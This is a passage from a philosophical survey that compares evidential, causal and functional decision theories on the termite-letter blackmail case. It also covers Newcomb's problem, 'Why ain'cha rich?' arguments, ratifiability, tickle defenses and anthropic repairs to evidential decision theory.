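Decision procedures can therefore differ in whether the agent updates and, separately, in how she connects her choice to the rest of the world. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, classify theories by both. In their graphs, each variable has a second node for the mechanism that governs it, and the mechanism behind a decision is the agent's decision rule. An "updateful" agent chooses an act and conditions on what she has observed, while an "updateless" agent chooses a decision rule without conditioning on her observations.

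Agents of either kind can be evidential, causal or functional. An evidential agent conditions on her choice. A causal agent intervenes in a model of physical causes, and a functional agent intervenes in a model that also has logical dependencies. Ordinary EDT and CDT are updateful, and FDT is updateless. Applied to the termite letter, the six formulas give these results:

| | Evidential | Causal | Functional |
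|---|---|---|---|
| Updateful | Pays | Refuses | Depends on whether she updates or intervenes first |
| Updateless | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

Causal and functional agents differ when someone else runs the same program. If two agents with identical code play a prisoner's dilemma, an updateless causal agent defects, because physically altering her own rule would not change her twin's. A functional agent cooperates because she treats the two rules as one. Both agents respond to the letter in the same way, because the sender bases the forecast on the homeowner's existing decision rule. Even in a purely physical model, a different rule would have produced a different forecast.

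MacDermott and colleagues, who know of no earlier discussion of an updateful FDT, say that it and EDT "intuitively disagree" about the letter. Whether they do depends on whether the homeowner intervenes on her act before or after she conditions on having the letter. In the model for updateful FDT, her choice of act affects her decision rule, and through it the prediction and the letter. Suppose she first sets her act to "pay" and then conditions on having the letter. The sender must have predicted that she would pay, and since a letter came, she has no termites. Paying therefore costs $1,000, and by the same reasoning refusing costs $1,000,000. The costs are the same under EDT, so she pays in both cases.

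If she instead updates on the letter first, she assigns some probability q to termites. Intervening on her act then changes the prediction and the letter but not the termites, so q is the same for both acts and she refuses. The disagreement that MacDermott and colleagues have in mind requires her to update before she intervenes, but their formula, read in Pearl's usual way, has her intervene first. The order makes no difference in CDT, where the letter is not downstream of the act.

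Under updateless EDT, the homeowner refuses to pay. She still treats her choice as evidence, but she compares decision rules without conditioning on having received the letter, and at that stage her choice of rule is not evidence about the house.

An ordinary evidential reasoner is troubled by a correlation between the homeowner's disposition and the state of her house, but this correlation appears only once the reasoner knows that a letter came. The letter is an effect of both, and learning that an event occurred links its otherwise unrelated causes. For example, if a car won't start and the battery turns out to be fine, an empty tank becomes more likely, although batteries and fuel have nothing to do with each other. A reasoner who does not condition on the letter therefore continues to treat the homeowner's disposition and the state of her house as unrelated.

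This protection fails if the disposition to pay was already correlated with termites. Suppose people who would pay such letters also tend to look after their houses, so that 0.9% of payers have termites and 1.1% of refusers do. A payer's expected loss is then $9,991 and a refuser's is $11,000. Under updateless EDT, the homeowner adopts the paying rule, even though adopting it doesn't make termites less likely. Under FDT or updateless CDT, she still refuses. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge a similar difference in the smoking lesion problem, but they consider such problems questionable and think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

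The same results hold if the sender uses a looser rule. In OR Blackmail, a variant from *A Trilemma Regarding Newcomblike Problems*, the homeowner has a 50% chance of termites that would cost $100,000. A predictor writes to everyone who has termites or would pay $1,000, or both. A payer always gets the message, so it gives her no evidence about termites, and her chance of having them stays at 50%. A refuser who gets it is almost certain to have termites. Paying is therefore not evidence against termites, but under EDT she still pays, because she prefers an expected loss of $51,000 to one of about $100,000. Before the message, a payer expects to lose $51,000 and a refuser $50,000, so she refuses under any of the three updateless procedures.

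### What FDT still lacks

FDT relies on what philosophers call logical counterfactuals, or counterlogicals, which suppose that a logical or mathematical falsehood is true. Nobody knows how to evaluate these in general. If the homeowner's algorithm in fact returns "refuse", then the statement that it returns "pay" is a mathematical falsehood, like the statement that 6288 + 1048 is 3159. To evaluate paying, she has to know what would be the case if that falsehood were true. Standard logic can't tell her, because anything follows from a contradiction.

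Soares and Fallenstein use a procedure that searches for proofs to show the difficulty. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for an option that provably leads to each. Suppose it evaluates a program that always returns "low", in a setting where "high" would earn 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. The procedure can prove that the program never returns "medium". From that it can prove that if the program did return "medium", it would earn 3. It may therefore report "medium" as the best option.

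The error does not arise when the procedure evaluates its own options, because it can't prove ahead of time that it will reject one of them. But that version needs an unlimited ability to determine which statements have proofs, and it can't handle chance outcomes. Using probabilities instead of proofs brings back EDT's old problem that conditional probabilities are undefined when the condition has probability zero.

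Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operation that updates a model on the supposition that a logical sentence is true, but they do not know how to define one. Their formula for FDT instead requires someone to supply a finished graph of the logical dependencies. They call the task of discovering those dependencies from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" for FDT. A researcher can learn about physical causes by assigning acts to people at random and watching what happens, but MacDermott and colleagues could not say, even in principle, what experiment would reveal the effects of changing an algorithm's output everywhere at once. They therefore credit updateless EDT with a practical advantage, because its user needs only ordinary probabilities.

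A related difficulty is that a human sender would rely on a rough picture of the homeowner's character, not run an exact copy of her algorithm. Soares and Levinstein accept that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar enough for their outputs to vary together, and that no full account exists.

These gaps matter little in the case of the letter. The homeowner needs to know only that her algorithm's output does not influence the termites, and no plausible theory of logical counterfactuals would imply that it does. Even if the sender's forecast did not depend on her algorithm, paying would still cost her $1,000 whenever a letter came. The gaps matter more in Newcomb's problem, where FDT's case for taking one box depends entirely on the link between the algorithm and the forecast.

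### What each procedure leaves out

The homeowner could ignore the letter by refusing to believe it, by not treating her choice as evidence about the termites, or by choosing with the probabilities she had before it arrived. None of the procedures requires her to doubt that the sender followed the stated rule. The entry for updateful FDT assumes that she updates before she intervenes.

| Procedure | Disbelieves the letter | Ignores what her choice indicates about termites | Chooses by the earlier probabilities | Response |
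|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | No | No | No | Pays |
| CDT | No | Yes | No | Refuses |
| Updateful FDT | No | Yes | No | Refuses |
| Updateless CDT | No | Yes | Yes | Refuses |
| FDT | No | Yes | Yes | Refuses |
| Updateless EDT | No | No, but her choice of rule normally indicates nothing | Yes | Refuses, unless payers already have fewer termites |

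## Is paying the letter a mistake?

Being a payer costs the homeowner $990 on average, which has been the main complaint against EDT so far. EDT's defenders can instead cite the average among only the people who get the letter.

### The argument from riches

One-boxers have long argued this way about Newcomb's problem. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, records their taunt to two-boxers: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, call this the best-known argument for EDT. Their version, which Weatherson (2024) quotes in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, starts from the premise that one-boxers make more on average than two-boxers. Everyone can see this, so one-boxing foreseeably does better, and CDT therefore commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option. Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box.

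The same steps seem to favor paying. Among people who get a letter from an infallible sender, payers lose $1,000 and refusers lose $1,000,000, and anyone who understands the sender's rule can see this in advance. An evidentialist can pay while knowing that the money won't repair her house, and if she then concludes that the house is sound, she is right. If a critic points out that some payers have termites and never get a letter, she can answer that she has a letter, so she isn't one of them, and ask why their losses should count in her decision.

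### Which homeowners to compare

Suppose the sender is right 99% of the time and the rumor has a 1% chance of being true. Because the sender sometimes makes mistakes, a few people with termites do pay, which makes it easier to see what this argument leaves out.

| Homeowners compared | Payers' average loss | Refusers' average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who faces the scheme | $10,980 | $10,000 |
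| Everyone who gets a letter | $1,102 | $500,000 |
| Those who get a letter and have termites | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Those who get a letter and have no termites | $1,000 | $0 |

Payers do better on average only when all recipients are counted together. Refusers do better both among recipients with termites and among those without, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Half of the refusers who get a letter have termites, compared with about one in 9,800 of the payers who get one, and the extra termite damage outweighs the $1,000 that refusers save.

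In *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Ahmed's defense of EDT, Schwarz argues that the dispute is about which of these groupings to use. Ahmed compares people who have the same information when they choose, which here means everyone who gets a letter. Schwarz would compare people who share every relevant fact outside their control, including whether they have termites. Followers of FDT compare everyone in the same general type of situation, so they would include homeowners who never hear from the sender.

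In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers do better on both Ahmed's grouping and FDT's, because everyone gets to choose and nobody learns anything about the opaque box first. A one-boxer can therefore cite average payoffs without deciding which grouping matters. She does have to decide in the letter case, because only Ahmed's grouping supports paying.

He uses it because a result counts as foreseeable only if the agent could foresee it from their own evidence. Schwarz replies that judging acts by their expected payoff on that evidence, using ordinary conditional probabilities, is just EDT, so the argument assumes what it was meant to prove. But Schwarz admits to having no neutral reason for holding the termites fixed, and thinks that arguments from riches always beg the question.

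The philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already raised the issue with a bet on baseball, which Schwarz describes. The Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before betting, the agent hears from a perfect predictor whether her bet will win. If she hears that it will win, the Red Sox bet pays more, and if she hears that it will lose, the Red Sox bet loses less. An agent who follows EDT therefore always bets on the Red Sox and on average loses 70 cents a game, while one who follows CDT bets on the Yankees and on average makes 70 cents.

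Ahmed and Price object that this average covers the wrong population of acts, and that the example is subtly incoherent. An evidentialist can make the first objection to the termite letter too. The second objection is weaker there, because the sender doesn't have to foresee how a bet will turn out, and the case works even if the sender is often wrong.

### Equal opportunities

Wells proposes in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* that these comparisons of people's success reflect the quality of their decisions only if the people had equal opportunities. In Wells's example, Bluecomb, an observer has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box for anyone who seemed to have blue eyes. Blue-eyed people who take one box end up far richer than green-eyed people who take both, even though each of these one-boxers gave up $1,000 for no reason. Wells thinks that one-boxers in Newcomb's problem get rich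 in the same way, because the predictor gave them better boxes to choose from.

By this test, the comparison of recipients is unfair. Refusers who get a letter are more likely to have termites than payers who get one, and neither group can change that by paying or refusing. Among all homeowners, the opportunities are equal, since 1% of payers and 1% of refusers have termites.

Wells also devised a case in which everyone has the same chances and followers of EDT still end up poorer. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor forecasts her choice and then sets a light. The light is on if the box holds the check and the forecast is that she will take it for free. It is off if the box holds the invoice and the forecast is that she will pay. In the other two cases, the predictor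 tosses a coin.

Like the letter, the light depends on both a fact she can't affect and a forecast of her own act. Suppose the predictor is perfect and she sees that the light is on. If she buys, the box must contain the check, so she makes $3,000. If she takes the box for free, it has a one in three chance of containing the invoice, and she can expect about $2,667. Under EDT she buys, and a similar calculation leads her to buy if the light is off. She can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 to avoid looking at the light. She loses $1,000 a round on average, while a follower of CDT looks, takes the box for free and makes $1,000.

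In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed denies that Wells has found a decision problem in which this is true. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects that the two agents have different evidence from the start because they expect to choose differently. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer expects the opaque box to be empty and a one-boxer expects it to be full. If differing expectations invalidate a comparison, they invalidate the original argument for one-boxing. They would also invalidate the comparison of people who hold the termite letter, since a confirmed payer infers that her house is sound and a confirmed refuser infers that it isn't.

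Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, attacks the appeal to opportunity. In a Frankfurt case, an example from the debate about free will, someone stands ready to force an agent's choice but never has to, because the agent makes that choice anyway. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts the usual claim that such an agent lacks opportunities can't also say that two-boxers never had the opportunity to get more than $1,000. People who reject the usual claim can still use the defense.

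### Testing acts and testing theories

A more direct objection to comparing all homeowners is that most of the refusers never get a letter, so they never decide whether to pay. The comparison measures what happens to people who are disposed to pay, but the homeowner with the letter wants to know whether to pay now.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats this as a question of experimental design. A decision theorist, like a scientist testing a drug, has to choose an independent variable to vary while controlling for everything else. To test an act, the theorist holds fixed whatever the act can't cause. A test of decision theories starts earlier, when an agent could adopt a theory, and counts everything that follows from having it, including how predictors respond.

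The two experiments give different results in Newcomb's problem. When only the act varies, two-boxing is more effective, but when the theory varies, people whose theory recommends one-boxing get richer. Greene thinks this difference is what the two sides are really arguing about. With the termite letter, both experiments favor refusing, which saves $1,000 when only the act varies and, if the sender is infallible, $990 on average when the theory varies.

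An experiment would favor paying only if the experimenter left the forecast uncontrolled and recorded how well people do after each act. Greene calls this design nonstandard because it is meant to find a correlation rather than an effect, but he doubts that this will bother evidentialists, who already deny that rational choice depends on causes.

Greene leans toward testing decision theories by how well their followers do. He finds it odd to say that rationality can hold an agent back, as false beliefs and bad luck do. If people differed only in how they decide, one might expect the most rational to do best. EDT's success in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate it by this standard, because the success doesn't carry over to a version in which both boxes are transparent. Followers of EDT take both boxes in that version, so the predictor usually leaves them only $1,000.

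Weatherson gives a reason to be cautious about this standard. In his example, a player sees a coin toss and makes one of two announcements, and a demon who has predicted her strategy guesses how the coin landed. A follower of EDT averages 42 units, compared with 127 for a follower of one version of CDT. But the ranking reverses if one payoff for heads drops from 400 to below 60, even though the two theories disagree only about what to do on tails. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists can't coherently use the argument from riches, but he doesn't conclude that EDT is false.

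Refusers' advantage is more robust in the termite case. They do better on average whatever the size of the demand or the chance of termites, as long as termites aren't certain and are equally common among payers and refusers. But a follower of CDT can't justify refusing by that average, because by the same standard she would be wrong to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her reason for refusing is that she saves $1,000 whether or not she has termites.

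### Managing the news

So the averages won't persuade anyone who already accepts EDT. The remaining question is whether good news is worth paying for when the payment doesn't help make it true. When Lewis accused EDT of managing the news, in his paper *Causal Decision Theory*, he specified that the news was about matters outside the agent's control.

He also compared the agent to an ostrich, but Isaacs and Levinstein report Ahmed's observation that a theory can be ostrich-like in several senses. In some senses every standard theory is ostrich-like, and in others not even EDT is. Ahmed prefers to reserve the word for theories that recommend manipulating one's own beliefs. EDT doesn't recommend that, because by the homeowner's present beliefs, a pill that made her certain her house was sound would leave termites just as likely. She pays because, by those same beliefs, recipients who pay do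 have sound houses.

The ostrich is a poor image for her because she isn't hiding from the truth. The more exact charge is that she pays for a sign of something valuable without getting the valuable thing itself. Isaacs and Levinstein illustrate this with a company that predicts migraines and warns its customers the day before. For an extra fee, it also sends false warnings at random, so that each warning is less alarming. Customers who pay the fee have just as many migraines as before.

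Willingness to pay has the same effect on the termite letter. It makes letters far more common and each one less alarming, but it doesn't change how many houses have termites.

Isaacs and Levinstein point out that an agent following EDT wouldn't buy the false warnings in advance, because her risk of migraine would be the same either way. But once a warning came, she would be pleased to learn she had bought them. The homeowner's attitude to being a payer changes in the same way when the letter arrives.

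One-boxing doesn't prove that an agent manages the news, since a follower of FDT takes one box for other reasons. Isaacs and Levinstein give cohesive decision theory as another example. This is the philosopher Christopher Meacham's proposal that an agent should do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the beginning of her life. It also favors one box, because an agent who could bind herself before any prediction would choose to be a one-boxer. The same reasoning leads her to refuse to pay when she receives the letter, as FDT does. The letter is therefore better evidence for Lewis's charge than Newcomb's problem is, because there is no similar alternative reason to pay.

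An evidentialist can reply that she should want a sign of a sound house, and nothing in the case proves her wrong. As Isaacs and Levinstein observe, any sensible theory is optimal by its own measure, so the best argument against one is a case that makes its measure look foolish. The homeowner pays $1,000 even though she knows exactly where the money goes and that it does nothing for her house, which looks foolish to most people who are not already committed to EDT.

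### Is the sender picking on evidentialists?

A defender of EDT might blame the sender instead, arguing that a greedy predictor designed the scheme to exploit people who reason this way, and that any theory's followers will do badly if someone sets out to harm them. An imaginary two-boxer in *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality* makes a similar excuse, protesting that it isn't his fault if the predictor rewards only people with irrational dispositions.

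Some cases deserve this complaint. Schwarz imagines a dinner at which guests with a record of endorsing CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those with a record of endorsing EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. Nobody would take the better meals as evidence for CDT. Greene excludes such cases by requiring that the conditions for reward or punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory. Judging a decision theory by such cases, he says, would be like judging a flu treatment ineffective because someone had poisoned all the patients who received it.

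In a fair problem, the payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do, not on which theory she follows. The termite letter is fair in this sense because the sender's rule depends only on the termites and on whether the homeowner would pay. A follower of CDT who would pay out of nervousness gets the same letters as an evidentialist, and someone who admires EDT but would refuse gets the same letters as anyone else who would refuse. Schwarz's dinner is unfair because an evidentialist gets a bad meal whatever she orders.

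The sender's motive doesn't change this. A shop that puts sweets by the till hopes for impulsive customers, but it charges everyone the same price.

Lewis proved that nobody can openly reward a choice for being irrational under EDT, because the expected reward would make the choice rational. His proof seems to protect EDT from enemies of this kind. Suppose a predictor announces that he will leave $1,000,000 for anyone he expects to make whichever choice is irrational under EDT. If that choice were taking one box, one-boxers could expect the million and two-boxers could not, so one-boxing would be rational. If it were taking both boxes, the same reasoning would make two-boxing rational. If the two choices were tied, neither would be irrational, so he would never leave the million, and two-boxing would then be better by $1,000, which breaks the tie. Every case leads to a contradiction, so the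 predictor can't do what he announces.

The letter case is compatible with Lewis's proof. At the moment of choice, paying is correlated with the better outcome, as EDT requires. Evidentialists do worse only when we also count homeowners who have no letter, and Lewis's proof doesn't cover them.

But losing in one fair problem doesn't refute a theory. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every fair problem, and followers of CDT do badly in Newcomb's problem and with some kinds of offer. The reason for the loss also matters. Two-boxers can say that a predictor denied them the million before they chose, whereas a payer had the same chance of a sound house as everyone else and is poorer because she gave money away.

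### What a payer must accept

Someone who still thinks that paying is right has to accept some awkward consequences. Before any letter arrives, she would rather be an agent who refuses. With an infallible sender and a 1% rumor, she would spend up to $990 on a device that made it impossible for her to pay. The device would have to be unbreakable, because once she had the letter, refusing would mean that she certainly had termites. If the sender's forecast took account of any escape, she would then spend up to $999,000 to get free and pay.

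Followers of decision theories other than EDT can also prefer to be a different kind of agent. Before the prediction in Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer would like to become a one-boxer, as Schwarz grants. But she wants this because it would cause the predictor to put more money in the boxes. The payer can't expect a better house by becoming a refuser, and would only gain protection from her own later decision to pay.

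Wells describes this as a failure of self-recommendation, because followers of EDT would sometimes arrange to follow another theory's advice if they could. Such an arrangement can be reasonable for someone who expects to become irrational, lose information or change her values. But the homeowner wants to prevent what she will do after reading an honest letter, even though she expects to learn something true from it, keep her values and reason correctly by her own standards.

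She must also accept that it can be worth paying to avoid free and accurate information. Wells gives an extreme example, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing. Under EDT she would take both boxes whatever she saw, so she expects the box to be empty if she looks. If the predictor is 90% reliable, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look.

Some philosophers say that such troubles don't count against a theory if they arise only for agents who can't bind themselves in advance. On that view, the payer's problem is that she has no way to commit herself to refusing. Wells replies that followers of CDT can't bind themselves either, yet they do better. A homeowner who follows CDT doesn't need to bind herself, because she wants to refuse both before and after the letter arrives.

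## Can evidential decision theory be repaired so that it refuses?

Defenders of EDT who don't want the homeowner to pay can adopt updateless EDT, but then she has to choose using probabilities she no longer holds. Other defenders have looked for a smaller change that would still save her the $1,000. Most of their proposals were first developed for Newcomb's problem or the smoking lesion, so it takes some work to see what they imply about the letter.

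### Knowing what one wants

The oldest proposal is Ellery Eells's tickle defense, which relies on self-knowledge. To see how it handles the smoking lesion, suppose 200 people in a town of 1,000 have the lesion. It gives 180 of them a love of smoking, and 40 of the other 800 people love smoking too. Half of the people who love smoking actually smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and nobody else does. The town then has 110 smokers, of whom 82% have the lesion, compared with 12% of the nonsmokers.

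A woman who knows that she loves smoking should compare herself only with other people who love it. Among them, 82% of smokers and 82% of abstainers have the lesion. So although smoking looks like terrible news, it gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, and under EDT she may as well smoke.

Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the general argument in symbols. Let C be the hidden cause, A the act, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a metatickle. Eells assumes that C can influence a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows T, then, C makes no difference to how likely the act is:

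Pr(A | T and C) = Pr(A | T and not C)

Independence runs in both directions, so the act tells her nothing more about C. It also tells her nothing more about the state S that C brings about:

Pr(S | A and T) = Pr(S | T)

She now assigns S the same probability whichever act she considers, and EDT gives the same advice as CDT.

Evidential Blackmail was meant to survive this argument. The researcher predicts the outcome of the trading agent's reasoning, which the agent itself doesn't know until it has finished reasoning. Its final act can therefore still carry information that its desires don't.

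In the comments on Fallenstein's post, Abram Demski tried to construct a tickle defense anyway. Suppose the agent is going to pay. It can work this out and infer that the researcher expects payment. When it imagines refusing, it should still think that the researcher predicted payment, so refusing makes a scandal no more likely and saves $100 million. The agent therefore refuses, which contradicts the supposition.

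Demski thought this implausible. An agent that imagines refusing will probably imagine a world where the argument for paying failed and the researcher foresaw that it would, which is a world with a scandal.

Demski then made the reply more precise by giving the agent a "chicken rule", which makes it do something else if it can prove which act it will take. The rule stops the agent from ruling out any of its options in advance, so it can always consider what each one would indicate. It can't prove that it will pay, because it doesn't know whether the chicken rule will be triggered. But it knows that the researcher will predict correctly, so refusing still indicates a scandal, and it pays. Demski concluded that the chicken rule defeats the tickle defense.

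That conclusion is about one design of agent, but it shows that the defense works only if the agent knows enough about itself that its act gives it no new evidence about the forecast. If the forecaster is perfect, an agent whose rules forbid it to be sure what it will do can't know that much.

### A causal agent that pays

Self-knowledge can even push a causal agent toward paying. Demski has examined agents built on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Such an agent can use the method to predict its own decisions, and its predictions improve with experience.

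Demski starts from the same idea as Eells. If an agent knows the state of its own deliberation, learning about the earlier causes of its act gives it no further evidence about what it will do. So if learning of some event would still change the probability it gives to its act, that event can't be one of those earlier causes. Demski infers that the agent should treat the event as an effect of the act.

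Once the letter has arrived, the termites are an event of this kind, because an agent that learned the house was infested could infer that it was going to refuse. An agent that follows the rule must therefore treat the termites as an effect of refusing, so it pays the $1,000 even though it is following CDT. Here self-knowledge makes a causal agent behave like an evidential one, which is the reverse of what Eells hoped.

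A follower of CDT can reject the rule, since the termites were in the house before the letter was written. The rule appeals to designers whose agents have to learn what depends on their choices without being given a causal graph, but the homeowner already knows how termites get into houses.

Demski later noticed that these agents, causal or evidential, may refuse after all, for a reason that Demski considered terrible. Suppose the agent follows a looser chicken rule: if it is more than 95% sure of what it will do, it does something else. Suppose it also faces the scheme many times, and termites turn up in only one round in a thousand. If it received a letter and paid in at least 5% of rounds, it would be paying in response to at least 98% of its letters. It would learn this and become more than 95% sure of paying, and the rule would then force it to refuse. So it can't keep paying that often,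 and in most rounds the sender finds that it would refuse.

The agent avoids most of the losses, but only because it is very confident that it will pay. The same mechanism makes it lose the prize in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Seeing a full box would make it too sure of taking one box, so it would take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty.

### How deliberation might end

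Eells's defense also leaves open how an agent comes to know her own beliefs and desires while they are still changing. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, emphasized the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, examines whether her deliberation would ever reach that point.

Huttegger discusses Newcomb's problem, but the stakes are the same as in the letter, $1,000 against $1,000,000. In both cases, a follower of EDT gives up the $1,000 only if the probability of the good fact is more than a tenth of a percentage point higher given that they give it up than given that they keep it.

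The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled deliberation as a gradual process in which the agent leans further toward whichever act currently looks better. As she becomes surer of what she will do, the gap shrinks toward zero. Eells would expect the gap to vanish and the agent to choose as CDT advises, but Skyrms showed that she can get stuck before that happens.

Suppose the homeowner's gap is proportional to x(1 − x), where x is her probability of refusing, and is 50 percentage points when she is equally inclined to pay and to refuse. At first she leans toward paying. When she is about 99.95% sure of paying, the gap has fallen to a tenth of a point and both acts look equally good, so she stops. She ends up refusing only if she started out more than 99.95% sure of refusing. Skyrms described the agent in this position in Newcomb's problem as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts".

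Huttegger replies that the agent has no reason to stop reflecting when the two acts look equally good. If her act is still correlated with the facts, she can learn more by examining her attitudes. In Huttegger's model she therefore keeps reflecting, and the gap keeps closing. She may lean toward one box for a while, but she eventually becomes certain that she will take both. With the letter's payoffs, the same process would end in refusal.

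The model assumes that reflection eventually removes the correlation. This is reasonable if the sender relies on traits the homeowner can discover in herself. But if the sender can foresee something about her act that she can't find by introspection, such as a last-minute change of mind, no amount of reflection will remove all of the correlation. Huttegger accepts that EDT and CDT still conflict when an agent thinks she might fail to carry out her choice. Khan adds that in Death in Damascus, where each city looks worse as the agent becomes surer of going there, the result depends on exactly how the correlation shrinks.

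### Would she stand by the decision?

Jeffrey also proposed a direct test, called ratifiability, that the homeowner should apply to each act. She supposes that she has decided on the act but hasn't yet carried it out. If carrying it out still looks at least as good as any alternative, the decision is ratifiable.

The test requires her to distinguish deciding from acting, so suppose that she sometimes fails to do what she decided. She might decide to pay and then forget to post the check, or decide to refuse and then pay by mistake. The result depends on whether the sender can foresee these failures.

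Say the rumor has a 1% chance of being true, and the sender predicts correctly 99% of the time when the agent acts as she decided. Suppose first that the sender predicts only her decision, not whether she carries it out. If she has decided to pay, her chance of termites after receiving the letter is about 0.01%, and forgetting to post the check doesn't change it. She expects to lose $1,102 if she pays and $102 if she doesn't, so she would rather forget, and paying fails the test. If she has decided to refuse, her chance of termites is 50% whether or not she pays by mistake, so she is content to refuse, and the repaired theory tells her to do so.

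Now suppose that the sender predicts the act itself, and predicts slips as accurately as everything else. If she decided to pay but forgot, the sender would probably have predicted that no money would come, so the letter would be evidence of termites and she would expect to lose $500,000. She is therefore glad to post the check, and paying now passes the test. Refusing now fails it, because if she had decided to refuse, she would hope to pay by mistake.

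Between these extremes, there is a range in which both fail. The table shows her expected losses at three levels of foresight.

| Share of slips the sender foresees | Decided to pay: loss if she pays | Decided to pay: loss if she slips | Decided to refuse: loss if she refuses | Decided to refuse: loss if she slips | Ratifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,102 | $102 | $500,000 | $501,000 | Refusing |
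| 5% | $1,102 | $531 | $500,000 | about $162,000 | Neither |
| 99% | $1,102 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,102 | Paying |

Refusing stops being ratifiable once the sender foresees slightly more than 1% of slips, and paying becomes ratifiable only when the sender foresees just under 10%. Between those points, the agent would regret either decision. This is a familiar objection to ratifiability requirements, and it is Isaacs and Levinstein's main reason for doubting them.

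So the test works as a repair only against a sender who knows the homeowner's intentions but almost nothing about whether she will carry them out. The original story doesn't describe such a sender. Its sender predicts what she *would do* on receiving the letter, which suggests a prediction of her act rather than her intentions.

Ratifiability also rules out one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the predictor tracks decisions, because an agent who has decided to take one box would then rather take both. An evidentialist who adopts the test to avoid paying for the letter therefore loses the million, which was the basis of the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT.

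### Could the reader be the simulation?

A different repair depends on how the sender makes the forecast. If the sender runs a detailed simulation of the homeowner reading the letter, it seems to the simulated homeowner, too, that she is holding it. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that anyone in such a case should be unsure whether she is real or simulated. If she could tell, the simulated and real homeowners might decide differently, and the simulation would no longer serve its purpose. Treutlein thinks this uncertainty makes the reasoning of ordinary decision theories "more updateless".

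To see whether this is enough, suppose the rumor has a 1% chance of being true and the forecasts are perfect. The sender runs exactly one simulation of the homeowner reading the letter, whether or not her house has termites, and then decides whether to post a real letter. The simulated and real readers both care only about the real homeowner's money. How many readers there are depends on what she does.

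| | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | One simulated reader | One simulated reader and one real reader |
| She refuses | One simulated reader and one real reader | One simulated reader |

She now has to decide what the letter in front of her indicates about the house. This is a question about self-locating belief, meaning belief about who, where or when one is, and philosophers disagree about how to answer it. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (DiGiovanni 2024) compares the main rules for forming such beliefs.

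Under the most cautious rule, an observation rules out only the possibilities in which nobody makes it. Here someone reads the letter whether or not she pays and whether or not there are termites, so she rules out nothing, and the chance of termites stays at 1% for both acts. The expected loss is $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, the same as before any letter arrived. She therefore refuses, as an updateless agent would, even though she has updated in the ordinary way.

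Under the self-indication assumption, she instead weights each possibility in proportion to the number of observers in it who are in her position. If she pays, the weights are 0.01 × 1 for a house with termites and 0.99 × 2 for a house without them, so the chance of termites is about 0.5%. If she refuses, the weights are 0.01 × 2 and 0.99 × 1, so the chance is about 2%. She expects to lose about $6,000 if she pays and about $19,800 if she refuses, so she still pays.

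Running more simulations would help, because one extra real reader would then make little difference to the weights. With 20 simulated readers in every case, the chance of termites is about 0.95% if she pays and 1.05% if she refuses, a difference too small to justify the payment. With 19, she would be barely willing to pay.

An evidentialist who wants to refuse might adopt the cautious rule for that reason. DiGiovanni calls this way of forming beliefs "bizarrely ad hoc", because what someone believes about the world shouldn't depend on how she thinks she ought to act. A person who is unsure whether EDT is true would also have to be unsure how to respond to evidence. DiGiovanni also points out that the cautious rule reliably leads a follower of EDT to the best prior policy only under two conditions. The agents who act alike must be exactly those with the same evidence, and each must care about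 the others' payoffs as much as her own. A simulated homeowner who cared only about her own next few minutes would break the second condition.

More basically, the proposal also does nothing if the sender forecasts without creating another reader, for example by studying the homeowner's past behavior or by proving a theorem about a trading agent's code. EDT would then recommend refusing an honest and accurate sender who creates another reader and paying one who doesn't, even though their letters were identical and paying had no effect on the house in either case.

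### Sending the letter to spam

An agent that foresees the scheme can keep EDT as it is and arrange never to see the message, as Demski suggested with the spam folder. The homeowner would spend up to $990 on such a filter, the same as on a device that stopped her from paying.

The filter has to conceal even the fact that a message came. If she saw the sender's name in her spam folder, she would know that the condition for sending the letter held, and under EDT she would want to retrieve it and pay, just as if she had read it. She also has to know about the scheme beforehand. In the usual telling, the letter explains the rule, so anyone who learns the rule that way is too late to filter the letter out.

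Demski considered blocking the messages less pathological than paying, but still "an odd news-management strategy". Fallenstein agreed, and took this strategy as a sign that EDT isn't stable under self-modification, because an agent that follows EDT would change itself or its surroundings to avoid acting on it later. Fallenstein noted that CDT has a similar weakness, since its followers would pay to become one-boxers before Newcomb's predictor examined them.

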